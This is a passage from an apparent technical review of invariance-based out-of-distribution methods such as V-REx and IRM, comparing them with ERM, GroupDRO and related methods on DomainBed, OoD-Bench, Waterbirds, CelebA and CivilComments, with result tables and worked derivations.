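2. Split every environment 80/20. The larger parts serve for training and the final test, the smaller parts for choosing hyperparameters.
3. Train with 20 random combinations of hyperparameters. For V-REx, the penalty weight ranges from 0.1 to 100,000, and the number of training steps before the full penalty applies ranges from 1 to 10,000.
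4. Choose one of the 20 models with a selection rule.
5. Repeat everything three times with new random choices, and report the mean and its standard error.

For the 2021 version, this meant training 58,000 models. On all datasets except the two based on MNIST, the models were ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, with random crops, flips and colour changes applied to the training images.

DomainBed reports separate results for three selection rules:

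- *Training-domain validation* picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pooled validation parts of the training environments.
- *Leave-one-domain-out validation* trains extra models, each without one of the training environments, and tests each on the environment it missed. The settings with the best average accuracy then go into a final model trained on all the training environments.
- *Test-domain validation*, also called the oracle, picks the model with the highest accuracy on the validation part of the test environment. It looks only at the end of each training run, so it cannot choose a stopping point.

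Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider the oracle a valid way to benchmark methods, because it uses data that nobody would have in practice. They include it because some algorithms, which they consider incomplete, come without a rule for choosing hyperparameters.

### No reliable gain over ERM

With training-domain validation, ERM averaged 66.6% over the seven datasets, V-REx 65.6% and IRM 65.4%. CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across environments, did best with 67.5%. No improvement over ERM was statistically significant. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their own results CORAL led ERM by 65.0% to 63.2% with leave-one-domain-out validation. V-REx scored 60.6% under that rule, below ERM.

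In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues had already run V-REx on the four DomainBed datasets that need the least compute, using training-domain validation. They compared it with ERM scores taken from the first version of DomainBed. The table shows their comparison above the 2021 one, in which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran both V-REx and ERM.

| | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
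|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, Krueger and colleagues | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |
| ERM, DomainBed 2020 | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| V-REx, DomainBed 2021 | 51.8 | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 |
| ERM, DomainBed 2021 | 51.5 | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 |

Averaged over the four datasets, V-REx and ERM differ by at most 0.1 points in either comparison. On PACS, V-REx is slightly ahead in one comparison and slightly behind in the other. ERM's score on OfficeHome changed by a point between the two versions of DomainBed, so none of the gaps between the methods is strong evidence that either is better.

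V-REx averaged one point less than ERM over all seven datasets, entirely because of DomainNet, where it scored 33.6% and ERM 40.9%. On the other six, it averaged 0.1 points more than ERM. V-REx can do badly when some environments are inherently harder than others, which may partly explain its low score on DomainNet, a mix of photographs and crude drawings. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because IRM should tolerate such differences better and still scored only 33.9%.

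The oracle results can be used to check whether a poor selection rule hid the benefits of V-REx. With test-domain validation, V-REx beat ERM by 9.2 points on Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its largest gain was 0.5 points, and it trailed ERM by 1.6 points on Terra Incognita and 11.2 on DomainNet. So outside Colored MNIST, V-REx did not clearly help even when its settings were chosen using data from the test environment. The small number of trials also seems to matter little, at least for ERM. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 100 hyperparameter combinations for ERM on PACS, it scored 85.2%, compared with 85.5% for 20.

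They also point out that many algorithms behave like ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight close to zero. A search that includes these settings will often end in a tie with ERM. They add that such a negative result holds only for the networks, datasets and tuning in the experiment.

### Why V-REx scores 52.1% and 68.7% on Colored MNIST

The original experiment tested V-REx only in the environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. DomainBed also holds out each of the other two environments and averages the three results. Its scores for each held-out environment show how much this matters:

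| Method and selection rule | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-REx, training-domain | 72.4 | 72.9 | 10.2 | 51.8 |
| ERM, training-domain | 71.7 | 72.9 | 10.0 | 51.5 |
| V-REx, leave-one-domain-out | 50.2 | 50.5 | 10.1 | 36.9 |
| ERM, leave-one-domain-out | 50.0 | 50.1 | 10.0 | 36.7 |
| V-REx, test-domain | 72.8 | 73.0 | 55.2 | 67.0 |
| ERM, test-domain | 71.8 | 72.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 |

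With training-domain validation, V-REx does well in two environments and fails almost completely in the third, where a model that relies on colour alone gets 10%. Its mean accuracy of about 52% is close to chance for a task with two classes, although it does not perform at that level in any single environment.

The 90% and 80% environments are easy for any method when held out. Without the 90% environment, colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 10% in the other. With equal amounts of data from each, that averages 45%, so colour is almost useless. Without the 80% environment, the average is 50%. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time, so ordinary training already favours it. Only holding out the 10% environment tests whether a method can ignore a colour cue that works well throughout the training data.

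Going from the original score to DomainBed's takes three steps:

| Change | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 68.7 | |
| Use DomainBed's setup with test-domain validation | 55.2 | −13.5 |
| Switch to training-domain validation | 10.2 | −45.0 |
| Average over the three held-out environments | 51.8 | +41.6 |

The 52.1% that Krueger and colleagues reported comes from their own run of the configuration in the last row. The sizes of the last two steps depend on their order. If averaging comes first, it adds 11.8 points, and changing the selection rule then lowers the score by 15.2 points. In either order, changing the selection rule lowers the score and averaging hides most of the drop. The first step combines several changes, including a different network and a random search in place of settings tuned for this task, and the published results do not separate their effects.

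Training-domain validation fails here because it favours models that use colour. In the pooled training environments, a model that uses only colour is right 85% of the time, compared with 75% for one that uses only shape. When choosing among 20 V-REx models, validation therefore tends to discard those in which the penalty has worked. The score of 10.2% shows that V-REx fails when combined with this selection rule, not that the penalty has no effect.

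Leave-one-domain-out validation cannot show which V-REx penalty weight works best on Colored MNIST. The dataset leaves two training environments, so each trial model trains on just one. The variance of a single risk is zero, so V-REx becomes ERM whatever the penalty weight. In two of the three cases, the selected settings also led to a final model that did no better than chance, for both V-REx and ERM.

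With test-domain validation, V-REx outperforms ERM in the 10% environment, 55.2% to 28.7%. When ERM gets the same search and the same access to test data, as it does here, V-REx's lead is 26.5 points, about half the 51.6 points in the original experiment. IRM reached 58.5%, but the standard errors are 4.0 points for V-REx and 3.3 for IRM, so this result does not distinguish the two.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

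Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) proposed in *OoD-Bench* that so many methods tie with ERM on DomainBed because most of them help with at most one of two kinds of shift. In *diversity shift*, some features occur only in the training data or only in the test data, as when a model trained on photographs has to classify sketches. In *correlation shift*, the same features occur in both, but their relation to the label changes, as with colour in Colored MNIST.

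The definitions assume that some features determine the label in the same way everywhere and that others do not determine it. Let z stand for a value of the features that do not determine the label, y for the label, and p and q for the training and test distributions. The values of z fall into a set S, where p(z) or q(z) is zero, and a set T, where both are positive. The two shifts are

D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

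D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z) q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. The definitions assume that the labels have the same proportions in the training and test data, which reweighting can achieve.

Waterbirds makes a convenient example. After reweighting to give the two types of bird equal shares, half of the training images have a water background, and 95% of those show waterbirds. In the test set, half of the images have a water background and half of those show waterbirds. For water, the sum over labels is |0.95 − 0.5| + |0.05 − 0.5| = 0.9, and it is the same for land. Each background has a weight of √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5, so

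D_cor = ½ × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.45

The diversity shift is zero because both backgrounds occur in both the training and test sets. If 30% of the test images showed birds in a city, a background absent from training, the city images alone would contribute ½ × 0.3 = 0.15 to D_div. The subpopulation shift in Waterbirds is thus a correlation shift, while most of DomainBed's datasets are closer to the city example.

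For real images, nobody has a list of the features z, so Ye and colleagues estimate both quantities from learned features:

1. Train a network to tell, from an image and its label, whether the example comes from the training or the test environment. The batches contain equal numbers from each environment and each class.
2. Take the eight features that the network computes from each image. To separate the environments well, these features must capture whatever differs between them.
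3. Fit a smooth density to the features from each environment.
4. Draw 10,000 points in the feature space. Points where either density is practically zero count towards diversity shift, and points where both are clearly positive count towards correlation shift.
5. Approximate the two integrals by weighted averages over these points.

On versions of Colored MNIST with a single training environment, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67 when colour disagreed with the label 10% of the time in training and 90% at test, compared with 0.8 from the formula. With 50% disagreement at test the values were 0.34 and 0.4, and with 10% both were zero. The estimates were somewhat low but in the right order. For the tumour images of Camelyon17, however, the estimated diversity shift was 1.07 ± 0.80, which exceeds the theoretical maximum and is too noisy to be of much use. The method also needs labelled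 test data, so it can be used to describe a benchmark but not to predict which shift a deployed model will face.

### Where V-REx and IRM rank

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and fifteen other algorithms on seven datasets, using DomainBed's code and random search but usually a smaller network, ResNet-18. They selected models by training-domain validation on PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita, and by test-domain validation on Colored MNIST and CelebA. For the other two datasets, they used a validation set that matched neither the training nor the test environments. One of these, NICO, consists of photographs of animals and vehicles in settings such as snow, forest and beach.

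| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ERM | V-REx | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 81.5 | 81.8 | 81.1 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 63.0 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 42.0 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 95.0 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 | 29.9 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 87.2 | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| NICO | 0.11 | 0.24 | 72.1 | 71.5 | 73.3 |

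Ye and colleagues ranked sixteen algorithms by giving each one +1 for every dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's standard error bar, −1 where it was below, and 0 otherwise. On the four datasets with diversity shift, V-REx and IRM both scored −1 and tied for seventh. On the three with correlation shift, V-REx scored +1 and tied for first with GroupDRO, while IRM scored 0, the same as ERM. IRM had the highest average accuracy on those three datasets at 73.0%, followed by V-REx at 71.7%, while ERM averaged 63.1%.

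This scoring does not measure the size of a difference. ERM's error bar on PACS was 0.0 after rounding, so V-REx's lead of 0.3 points there counted as much as its lead of 26.4 points on Colored MNIST.

OoD-Bench's Colored MNIST scores differ greatly from DomainBed's averages because OoD-Bench reports only the environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022, *The Two Dimensions of Worst-case Training and Their Integrated Effect*). DomainBed's oracle results for that environment are close to those of OoD-Bench: 55.2% and 56.3% for V-REx, 58.5% and 60.2% for IRM, and 28.7% and 29.9% for ERM.

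The shift estimates also help to explain DomainBed's ties. Apart from Colored MNIST, the DomainBed datasets that Ye and colleagues measured have a correlation shift of zero or, for DomainNet, 0.08, so they barely test whether V-REx can remove a spurious correlation. But training data can contain a harmful spurious correlation even when the estimate is zero. Suppose one species nearly always appears in front of the same rocks at a training camera, and those rocks never appear at the test camera. A model may learn to recognize the rocks instead of the animal, but the formula counts the rocks as diversity shift because they occur in only one environment.

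### Correlation shift without Colored MNIST

The advantage of V-REx on correlation shift disappears without Colored MNIST. V-REx was 0.1 points ahead of ERM on CelebA and 0.6 behind on NICO, both within ERM's error bars. Its ranking score over these two datasets is therefore 0, and IRM's is −1 because of its lower accuracy on CelebA. No algorithm has a positive score. The error bars on NICO are wide (1.6 points for ERM and 2.3 for V-REx), so a small benefit could have gone unnoticed, but V-REx had no gain comparable to the one on Colored MNIST.

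One likely reason is that the training environments differ less than those in Colored MNIST. In OoD-Bench's version of CelebA, a rule that predicts hair colour from gender alone is wrong on 3.8% of one training environment and 7.6% of the other. The variance of these error rates is 0.00036, about a seventh of the variance for a rule that uses only colour on Colored MNIST. On NICO, a rule that uses only the setting is wrong on 2.4% and 4.9%, and the variance is about a seventeenth of the Colored MNIST value. With the same penalty weight, V-REx would penalise either rule much less than it penalises the use of colour.

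The non-spurious feature is also more reliable in these datasets than shape is in Colored MNIST. Hair is visible in most photographs, and a network can learn to use it without any penalty. OoD-Bench tests CelebA on equal numbers from all four groups, where predicting hair color from gender alone would score 50%. ERM scores 87.2%, so it already relies largely on other features.

These CelebA results, however, are averages over the groups, not worst-group accuracies. An average of 87% could mean 48% on one group and 100% on the other three, so OoD-Bench does not show whether V-REx helps the group with the lowest accuracy. GroupDRO also used environments instead of groups in these experiments, so its scores do not show how well it performs with group labels.

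Huang and colleagues used OoD-Bench's rankings to design a new method, W2D. They took V-REx's first place on correlation shift as evidence that training on hard examples helps there. RSC, which hides the features a prediction depends on most, was one of the two leading methods on diversity shift, and they took this as evidence that training on hard features helps with that kind of shift. W2D selects the examples with the highest loss in each batch, applies RSC to them, and returns to whole batches towards the end of training. Huang and colleagues report that it was the only algorithm to rank above ERM on both kinds of shift. The rankings are weak support for their account of V-REx, because its first place depended on one artificial dataset, but the result for W2D may well hold.

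### The effect of the network

On DomainBed, using a larger network improved ERM's accuracy more than switching to any other algorithm did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained ERM on the five datasets of natural images and drawings, and it averaged 58.0% with a pretrained ResNet-18 and 63.3% with the larger pretrained ResNet-50. Extra image augmentation added less than one point with either network, although both had already been pretrained on augmented images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that for networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new environments depends mainly on ImageNet accuracy. The experiment compares networks of different sizes, so it does not test the effect of more or better pretraining data.

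Ye and colleagues chose ResNet-18 partly because they expected a weaker network to make differences between algorithms clearer. But under training-domain validation, V-REx stayed within one point of ERM on PACS and OfficeHome with either network. On NICO they used no pretraining, because its classes overlap with ImageNet's, and V-REx still did not beat ERM.

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking GA2Ms* that the type of model can also matter for diversity shift in tabular data. They cut connected regions out of 40 regression datasets and used them as test data. They then compared a model that adds up smooth functions of one or two variables with LightGBM, a widely used method based on decision trees. The smooth model lost significantly less accuracy in the missing regions. It used no environment labels or invariance penalty, and they attribute the result to its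 smoothness. They did not test correlation shift, where a smooth function of a spurious feature could be just as misleading as any other function.

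## V-REx and IRM against group-aware methods on four datasets

OoD-Bench leaves open how V-REx compares on the worst group with methods that use group labels. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, published such a comparison while testing LISA, a selective form of Mixup. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent, with standard deviations:

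| Method | Colored MNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 63.7 ± 1.9 | 47.8 ± 3.7 | 56.0 ± 3.6 |
| Reweighting | 66.0 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 1.3 | 83.3 ± 2.8 | 69.2 ± 0.9 |
| GroupDRO | 68.6 ± 0.8 | 90.6 ± 1.1 | 87.2 ± 1.6 | 70.0 ± 2.0 |
| V-REx | 70.2 ± 0.9 | 73.6 ± 0.2 | 86.7 ± 1.0 | 64.9 ± 1.2 |
| IRM | 70.3 ± 0.8 | 75.6 ± 3.1 | 77.8 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 2.1 |
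| CORAL | 69.5 ± 0.9 | 79.8 ± 1.8 | 76.9 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 1.3 |

V-REx beats ERM on every dataset, but ERM uses neither environments nor groups in training. Reweighting is a better baseline because it uses that information in the simplest way. V-REx beats reweighting by 4.2 points on Colored MNIST and 3.4 on CelebA, though the error bars nearly cover the CelebA gap. It trails reweighting by 14.4 points on Waterbirds and 4.3 on CivilComments. IRM and CORAL beat reweighting only on Colored MNIST.

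Yao and colleagues conclude that it is hard to design a penalty that works on many kinds of data, and that an unsuitable one can do harm. They may be right, but the scores in the table come from several experiments with different environments and amounts of tuning, so they do not isolate the effect of the penalties.

### Where the scores come from

The ERM and reweighting scores for Waterbirds and CelebA, including the error bars, are identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues. Sagawa and colleagues tried several strengths of weight penalty for each method and stopped training at the epoch with the best worst-group validation accuracy. On CivilComments, every score except that of V-REx matches the results of Koh and colleagues.

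Yao and colleagues list the environments as the two digit colours in Colored MNIST, the two backgrounds in Waterbirds and the eight identities in CivilComments. For CelebA, their overview lists hair colour as the environment and gender as the label, but their appendix describes the usual task, in which hair colour is the label and gender is the environment. The scores they have in common with Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the appendix is correct.

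The appendix also says that each training step draws a batch from every group, and explains how LISA mixes these batches. It does not say whether V-REx and IRM also used balanced batches, which matters because balancing batches by group is itself a group-aware method.

Unlike the original Colored MNIST, this version has a single training set, in which colour agrees with the label 80% of the time and 25% of the labels are flipped. The correlation must be reversed in the test set, despite the appendix's wording, because ERM's average test accuracy of 27.8% would not make sense otherwise. Suppose the two colours were the environments and the batches followed the training proportions. A model that uses only colour would be wrong on 20% of the red images and 20% of the green ones. Its risks would be equal, so V-REx would add no penalty. The model would also be more accurate on the training data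 than one that uses only shape, which would be wrong on 25% of each colour.

IRM would not reject the colour model either, because the best prediction from colour alone is the same in both environments. For each colour, it is the majority label with 80% confidence.

V-REx and IRM should then have behaved like ERM, which scored 0.0%. They scored about 70%, so the experiment almost certainly used balanced batches or treated the groups as environments. Either choice removes the advantage of relying on colour even without a penalty, as the 66.0% for reweighting shows. Most of the gain over ERM on this dataset can therefore come from balance, with the penalties adding at most about four points.

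### Backgrounds as environments

Using backgrounds as environments causes a further problem in Waterbirds. Waterbirds make up 56 of the 3,554 training images on land (1.6%) and 1,057 of the 1,241 on water (85.2%), so even a feature of the bird itself can have a different relation to the label in each environment.

Suppose a certain beak shape is visible in 90% of waterbirds and 10% of landbirds, whatever the background. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bird with this beak is a waterbird is

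- on land: (0.016 × 0.9) / (0.016 × 0.9 + 0.984 × 0.1) ≈ 13%
- on water: (0.852 × 0.9) / (0.852 × 0.9 + 0.148 × 0.1) ≈ 98%

The beak therefore violates IRM's condition, although IRM should keep it. A feature that identified the bird with certainty would satisfy the condition, but a network rarely has one. If all four groups were the same size, the probability would be 90% on both backgrounds, and the beak would satisfy the condition.

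A model that combines the beak with the background does satisfy the condition. It can predict 13% on land and 98% on water, which is the best prediction from these features in each environment. More generally, if the input reveals which environment it came from, the best predictor from the whole input is optimal in every environment. It also has the lowest possible risk, so IRM's ideal solution is the same as ERM's. In the original Colored MNIST, a single image does not reveal its environment, so a model cannot use this shortcut.

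V-REx does penalise the background-only rule here, since its error rates on land and water differ. But equal risks on the two backgrounds do not imply equal risks in the four groups. A model that misclassifies all 56 waterbirds on land, no other land images, and 20 of the images on water has an error rate of 1.6% in both environments. The variance is therefore practically zero, while worst-group accuracy is 0%. Waterbirds on land are too small a part of the land environment to affect the penalty much.

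Using gender as the environment in CelebA has the same weakness, because a model can misclassify every blond man and still have a low risk on men. V-REx's 86.7% on CelebA is hard to explain if the environments were defined by gender, unless the batches were also balanced.

### Groups as environments

If the groups themselves are the environments, the first term of the V-REx objective, the sum of the environments' risks, gives every group equal weight, however rare it is. V-REx therefore reweights the groups even without its penalty. A large penalty weight β pushes the model towards equal risks in all groups, which is close to what GroupDRO often achieves by lowering the highest risk.

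The two methods differ in how they treat the easy groups. With m groups and average risk R̄, a gradient step on the V-REx objective gives group g the weight

1 + (2β/m) · (R_g − R̄)

If three groups have a loss of 0.1 and a fourth has a loss of 0.9, the average loss is 0.3. With β = 10, V-REx gives the hard group a weight of 4 and each easy group 0. With β = 20, the weights are 7 for the hard group and −1 for each easy group. A negative weight means that V-REx trains the model to increase its loss on the easy groups, because this also reduces the variance. GroupDRO's weights cannot fall below zero. Negative weights may be one reason why the average accuracy of V-REx on Waterbirds was 88.0%, compared with 91.8% for GroupDRO and 95.1% for reweighting, although V-REx also had lower worst-group accuracy.

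Groups are a strange choice of environment for IRM because each contains only one label. The best classifier for a group always predicts that group's label with complete certainty, so one classifier can be optimal for both a group of waterbirds and a group of landbirds only if the features separate the two kinds of bird perfectly. On Colored MNIST, no features can separate the classes perfectly because some labels are flipped, so IRM's full constraint has no solution.

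The practical version, IRMv1, still has a meaning. Suppose a model always outputs +c or −c, where c is positive, and is right on a fraction a of a group. With cross-entropy as the loss, the derivative that IRMv1 squares is

c · (σ(c) − a), where σ(c) = 1/(1 + e^(−c))

σ(c) is the confidence the model assigns to its own answer, so the penalty is zero when confidence matches accuracy in every group. A colour-only model is right on all images in two groups and on none in the other two, and no single confidence matches both. A shape-only model is right on 75% of each group and passes with a confidence of 75%. With groups as environments, IRMv1 can thus reject colour, but it has become a check on accuracy and confidence instead of a search for invariant features. A model that outputs zero for everything also passes.

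CivilComments is the only dataset whose environments and sampling are documented, because Koh and colleagues ran IRM and CORAL on it. They first balanced only toxic against non-toxic comments, which gave the 69.2% in the reweighting row. Among non-toxic comments, accuracy was lowest on those that mention Black people, so they formed four environments from the toxicity label and whether a comment mentions Black people, and sampled equally from all four.

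| Training on CivilComments | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Balanced by label | 69.2 |
| Balanced by label and mention of Black people | 66.2 |
| The same four environments with the CORAL penalty | 65.6 |
| The same four environments with the IRM penalty | 66.3 |
| The same four environments with GroupDRO | 70.0 |

The IRM penalty changed the result by 0.1 points. In their search, Koh and colleagues had also selected the smallest available penalty weight for both IRM and CORAL, which suggests that a stronger penalty did not help. In Yao and colleagues' comparison, IRM therefore trailed reweighting by 2.9 points because of the choice of groups, not the penalty. Adding the second attribute slightly improved accuracy on comments that mention Black people but lowered it elsewhere, such as on non-toxic comments that mention LGBTQ people. Worst-group accuracy over sixteen groups can fall when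 training balances only four.

Results on similar data can change with the choice of environments. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* reports that IRM beat ERM in both accuracy and group fairness on a toxicity task derived from the same comments. In that task, mentions of an identity were correlated with toxicity in the training environments, and the correlation was reversed at test time, much as in Colored MNIST. Koh and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept because it uses a simplified dataset with artificial environments.

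### When a network fits all its training data

As on Colored MNIST, a network that memorises its training set leaves the V-REx and IRM penalties little to act on, and group-aware methods face the same problem. Suppose the loss on every training image is at most ε. Then

- the average loss is at most ε under any weighting of the groups,
- the worst group's loss is at most ε, and
- the variance of the risks is at most ε²/4, for any choice of environments.

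A solution with a tiny ε is close to optimal for ERM, reweighting, GroupDRO and V-REx, whether the network recognises the bird or relies on the background and has memorised the exceptions. For example, if the network outputs 10 in favour of the correct label for every image, the loss is about 0.000045 and the squared derivative in IRMv1 is about 0.0000002. The V-REx variance is below 10⁻⁹, so even with a weight of 10,000, the penalty adds less to the objective than the loss on one image.

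A perfect training score is a poor guide to test accuracy on the rare group. Sagawa and colleagues showed this for GroupDRO by training with three kinds of regularisation. The first was standard regularisation, which lets the network fit all the training data. The second multiplied the usual weight penalty by 10,000 on Waterbirds and 1,000 on CelebA, and the third stopped training after a few epochs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in training and at test. On MultiNLI, stronger weight penalties did not help.

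| Regularisation and dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | GroupDRO, training | GroupDRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Waterbirds | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Standard, CelebA | 99.9 | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 |
| Standard, MultiNLI | 99.9 | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty, Waterbirds | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty, CelebA | 40.4 | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 |
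| Early stopping, Waterbirds | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |
| Early stopping, CelebA | 14.2 | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Early stopping, MultiNLI | 78.6 | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, GroupDRO scored the same as ERM on CelebA, almost the same on MultiNLI, and 16.9 points higher on Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues nevertheless describe the two methods as similar on all three datasets. The Waterbirds gap suggests that the group weights can influence which of the many perfect fits to the training data the network reaches.

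Regularisation alone did not protect the rare group. It lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 21.3% in one setting and 6.7% in another. When a regularised network can no longer fit every image, the training objective affects which errors it makes. Minimising the average loss leads to errors on rare images first, whereas GroupDRO reduces those errors but allows more on common images.

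Differences in regularisation could also account for much of V-REx's and IRM's deficit on Waterbirds. Yao and colleagues list the standard weight penalty and up to 300 epochs among their settings for this dataset. If they used these settings for the invariance baselines, the regularisation was the same as when GroupDRO scored 76.9%, close to IRM's 75.6% and V-REx's 73.6%. The reweighting score of 88.0%, however, comes from a search over stronger penalties and stopping points.

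Yao and colleagues also measured the variance of the risks on test data. V-REx reduced it from 12.05 to 0.006 on Colored MNIST but only from 0.246 to 0.126 on Waterbirds. IRM, which does not penalise this variance directly, reached 0.124 on Waterbirds. So V-REx did not equalise the risks on the Waterbirds test images, as one would expect if its penalty had become negligible in training.

CelebA fits this account less well. The listed weight penalty is again the standard one, yet V-REx scored more than twice the 41.1% of unregularised GroupDRO. V-REx must have avoided fitting the training data completely or benefited from a well-chosen stopping point. CelebA's smallest group is also much larger, so memorising it takes longer than memorising 56 waterbirds on land. The choice of environments alone does not obviously explain IRM's lower score of 77.8%, which is lower still in other comparisons.

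### Inferring environments when none are labelled

If nobody has recorded useful environments, a method can try to construct them from a model's behaviour. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) does this in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary reference model, which will probably rely on the spurious attribute.
2. Keep the model fixed and divide the training examples into two environments so that its IRM penalty is as large as possible.
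3. Train a new model on these environments with an invariance method.

The second step looks for the split that gives the largest IRMv1 penalty, using the formula above. Suppose the reference model on the original Colored MNIST uses only colour and is right 85% of the time, with a confidence of 85%. In a random split, its confidence matches its accuracy in both environments, so the penalty is zero. The penalty is largest when one environment contains all the examples the model gets right and the other contains all those it gets wrong. Colour then agrees with the label 100% of the time in the first environment and never in the second, while shape agrees with it 75% of the time in both. This split shows that colour is unreliable much more clearly than the original environments do, where colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time.

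The method depends on the reference model making mistakes because it relies on the background. A model that has memorised the training set makes no mistakes there that could be used to form environments. If the model instead relies on the bird and errs mainly on blurred images, the environments will separate sharp images from blurred ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, take the environments from the model in training instead of a separate reference. The method works as follows:

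1. Train a network for five epochs with ERM (100 on Colored MNIST). It classifies an image by comparing its features with a prototype for each class, which is the normalised average of that class's features.
2. For every training example, subtract its similarity to the other class's prototype from its similarity to its own. Examples with a margin at or below the median form one environment and the rest the other.
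3. Continue training on the average of the two environments' risks plus the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties, and save the network at several points.
4. Freeze each saved network and fit a new last layer on group-balanced validation data, as in DFR. Keep the combination with the highest worst-group validation accuracy.

The first three steps use no group labels in the loss, though the choice of which networks to save depends partly on validation groups. The split is based on the idea that a network that relies on the background will give a waterbird on land a low margin, because the image is less typical of waterbirds.

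Wang and colleagues report that images whose background conflicts with the label make up 68% of the low-margin environment on Waterbirds and 1% of the high-margin one. These shares cannot refer to the training set, where only 240 of 4,795 images conflict, so they make up at most 10% of the low-margin half. The shares probably refer to test images, half of which conflict. If all 240 conflicting training images were in the low-margin half, a rule that uses only the background would have error rates of 10% and 0% in the two environments. The variance of these rates, 0.0025, would equal that of the colour rule in the original Colored MNIST. The environments are thus informative, but much less so than if 68% of the low-margin training images conflicted.

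This also limits what Wang and colleagues' theory can guarantee. With two environments, the higher risk equals the mean risk plus the standard deviation, so the V-REx penalty controls the risk in the worst inferred environment. To extend this result to the real groups, they add a term for the distance between each group and the nearest environment, but they do not measure this distance. On Waterbirds, waterbirds on land can make up at most 2.3% of either half of the training data. The distance for that group is therefore at least 0.977 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the bound on its error rate too loose to be useful.

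Wang and colleagues report the following worst-group accuracies, with the baselines taken from earlier papers. XRM, another method that infers groups, supplies them to GroupDRO here.

| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | none | 74.9 | 46.9 | 55.6 |
| XRM with GroupDRO | none | 88.1 | 89.1 | 72.2 |
| EIIL | to choose the model | 78.7 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
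| DFR | to fit the last layer and choose the model | 92.9 | 88.3 | 70.1 |
| ProME | to fit the last layer and choose the model | 93.1 | 89.3 | 78.7 |

EIIL beats ERM by a wide margin on CelebA but by only 3.8 points on Waterbirds, and it needs validation group labels to achieve these gains. XRM with GroupDRO does better than EIIL on all three datasets without any group labels, so inferred groups can work well when combined with a group-aware objective.

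ProME's high scores say little about invariance penalties. In a controlled test on Waterbirds, removing both penalties lowered worst-group accuracy from 78.9% to 73.0% before the last layer was refitted. Afterwards, the version without penalties scored 90.7% and the version with them 90.3%, a difference well within the error bars. A simpler split by training loss instead of margin reached 91.6%. (Prototype margins did beat a loss split in another of their Waterbirds tests, by 90.3% to 86.8%, but there the prototypes used group labels from the training set.)

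On CivilComments, the versions of ProME with and without penalties likewise ended within 0.34 points of each other after refitting, so most of the 8.6-point lead over DFR must come from something other than the penalties, possibly differences between the published experiments.

The refitted last layer accounts for most of ProME's performance on Waterbirds, and it depends on validation labels. Wang and colleagues kept the features fixed and fitted the last layer on group-balanced data from either the training or the validation set. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training data and 92.5% with validation data. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images compared with 56 in Waterbirds, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%. The features were learned from the training images, so they can separate the 56 images in Waterbirds' smallest group without generalising to new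 ones, and balancing the groups when refitting the last layer does not correct this.

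## Mixup and LISA on Waterbirds and CelebA

A network can memorise the 56 waterbirds on land partly because it sees the same 56 images in every pass over the data. Mixup trains on blends of random pairs instead, so the network hardly ever sees the same input twice. It uses no attribute labels, and its purpose is more general than subpopulation shift: it limits overfitting and so improves accuracy on test data that resemble the training data. From two examples (x_i, y_i) and (x_j, y_j), it makes

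x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j  and  ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

Mixup draws a new weight λ between 0 and 1 each time it blends images, usually from a beta distribution symmetric about one half. If λ is 0.7 for a landbird photo and a waterbird photo, each pixel in the blend is 0.7 times the landbird photo's value plus 0.3 times the waterbird photo's value, and the label is 70% landbird and 30% waterbird. The cross-entropy loss on the blend is 0.7 times the loss for "landbird" plus 0.3 times the loss for "waterbird".

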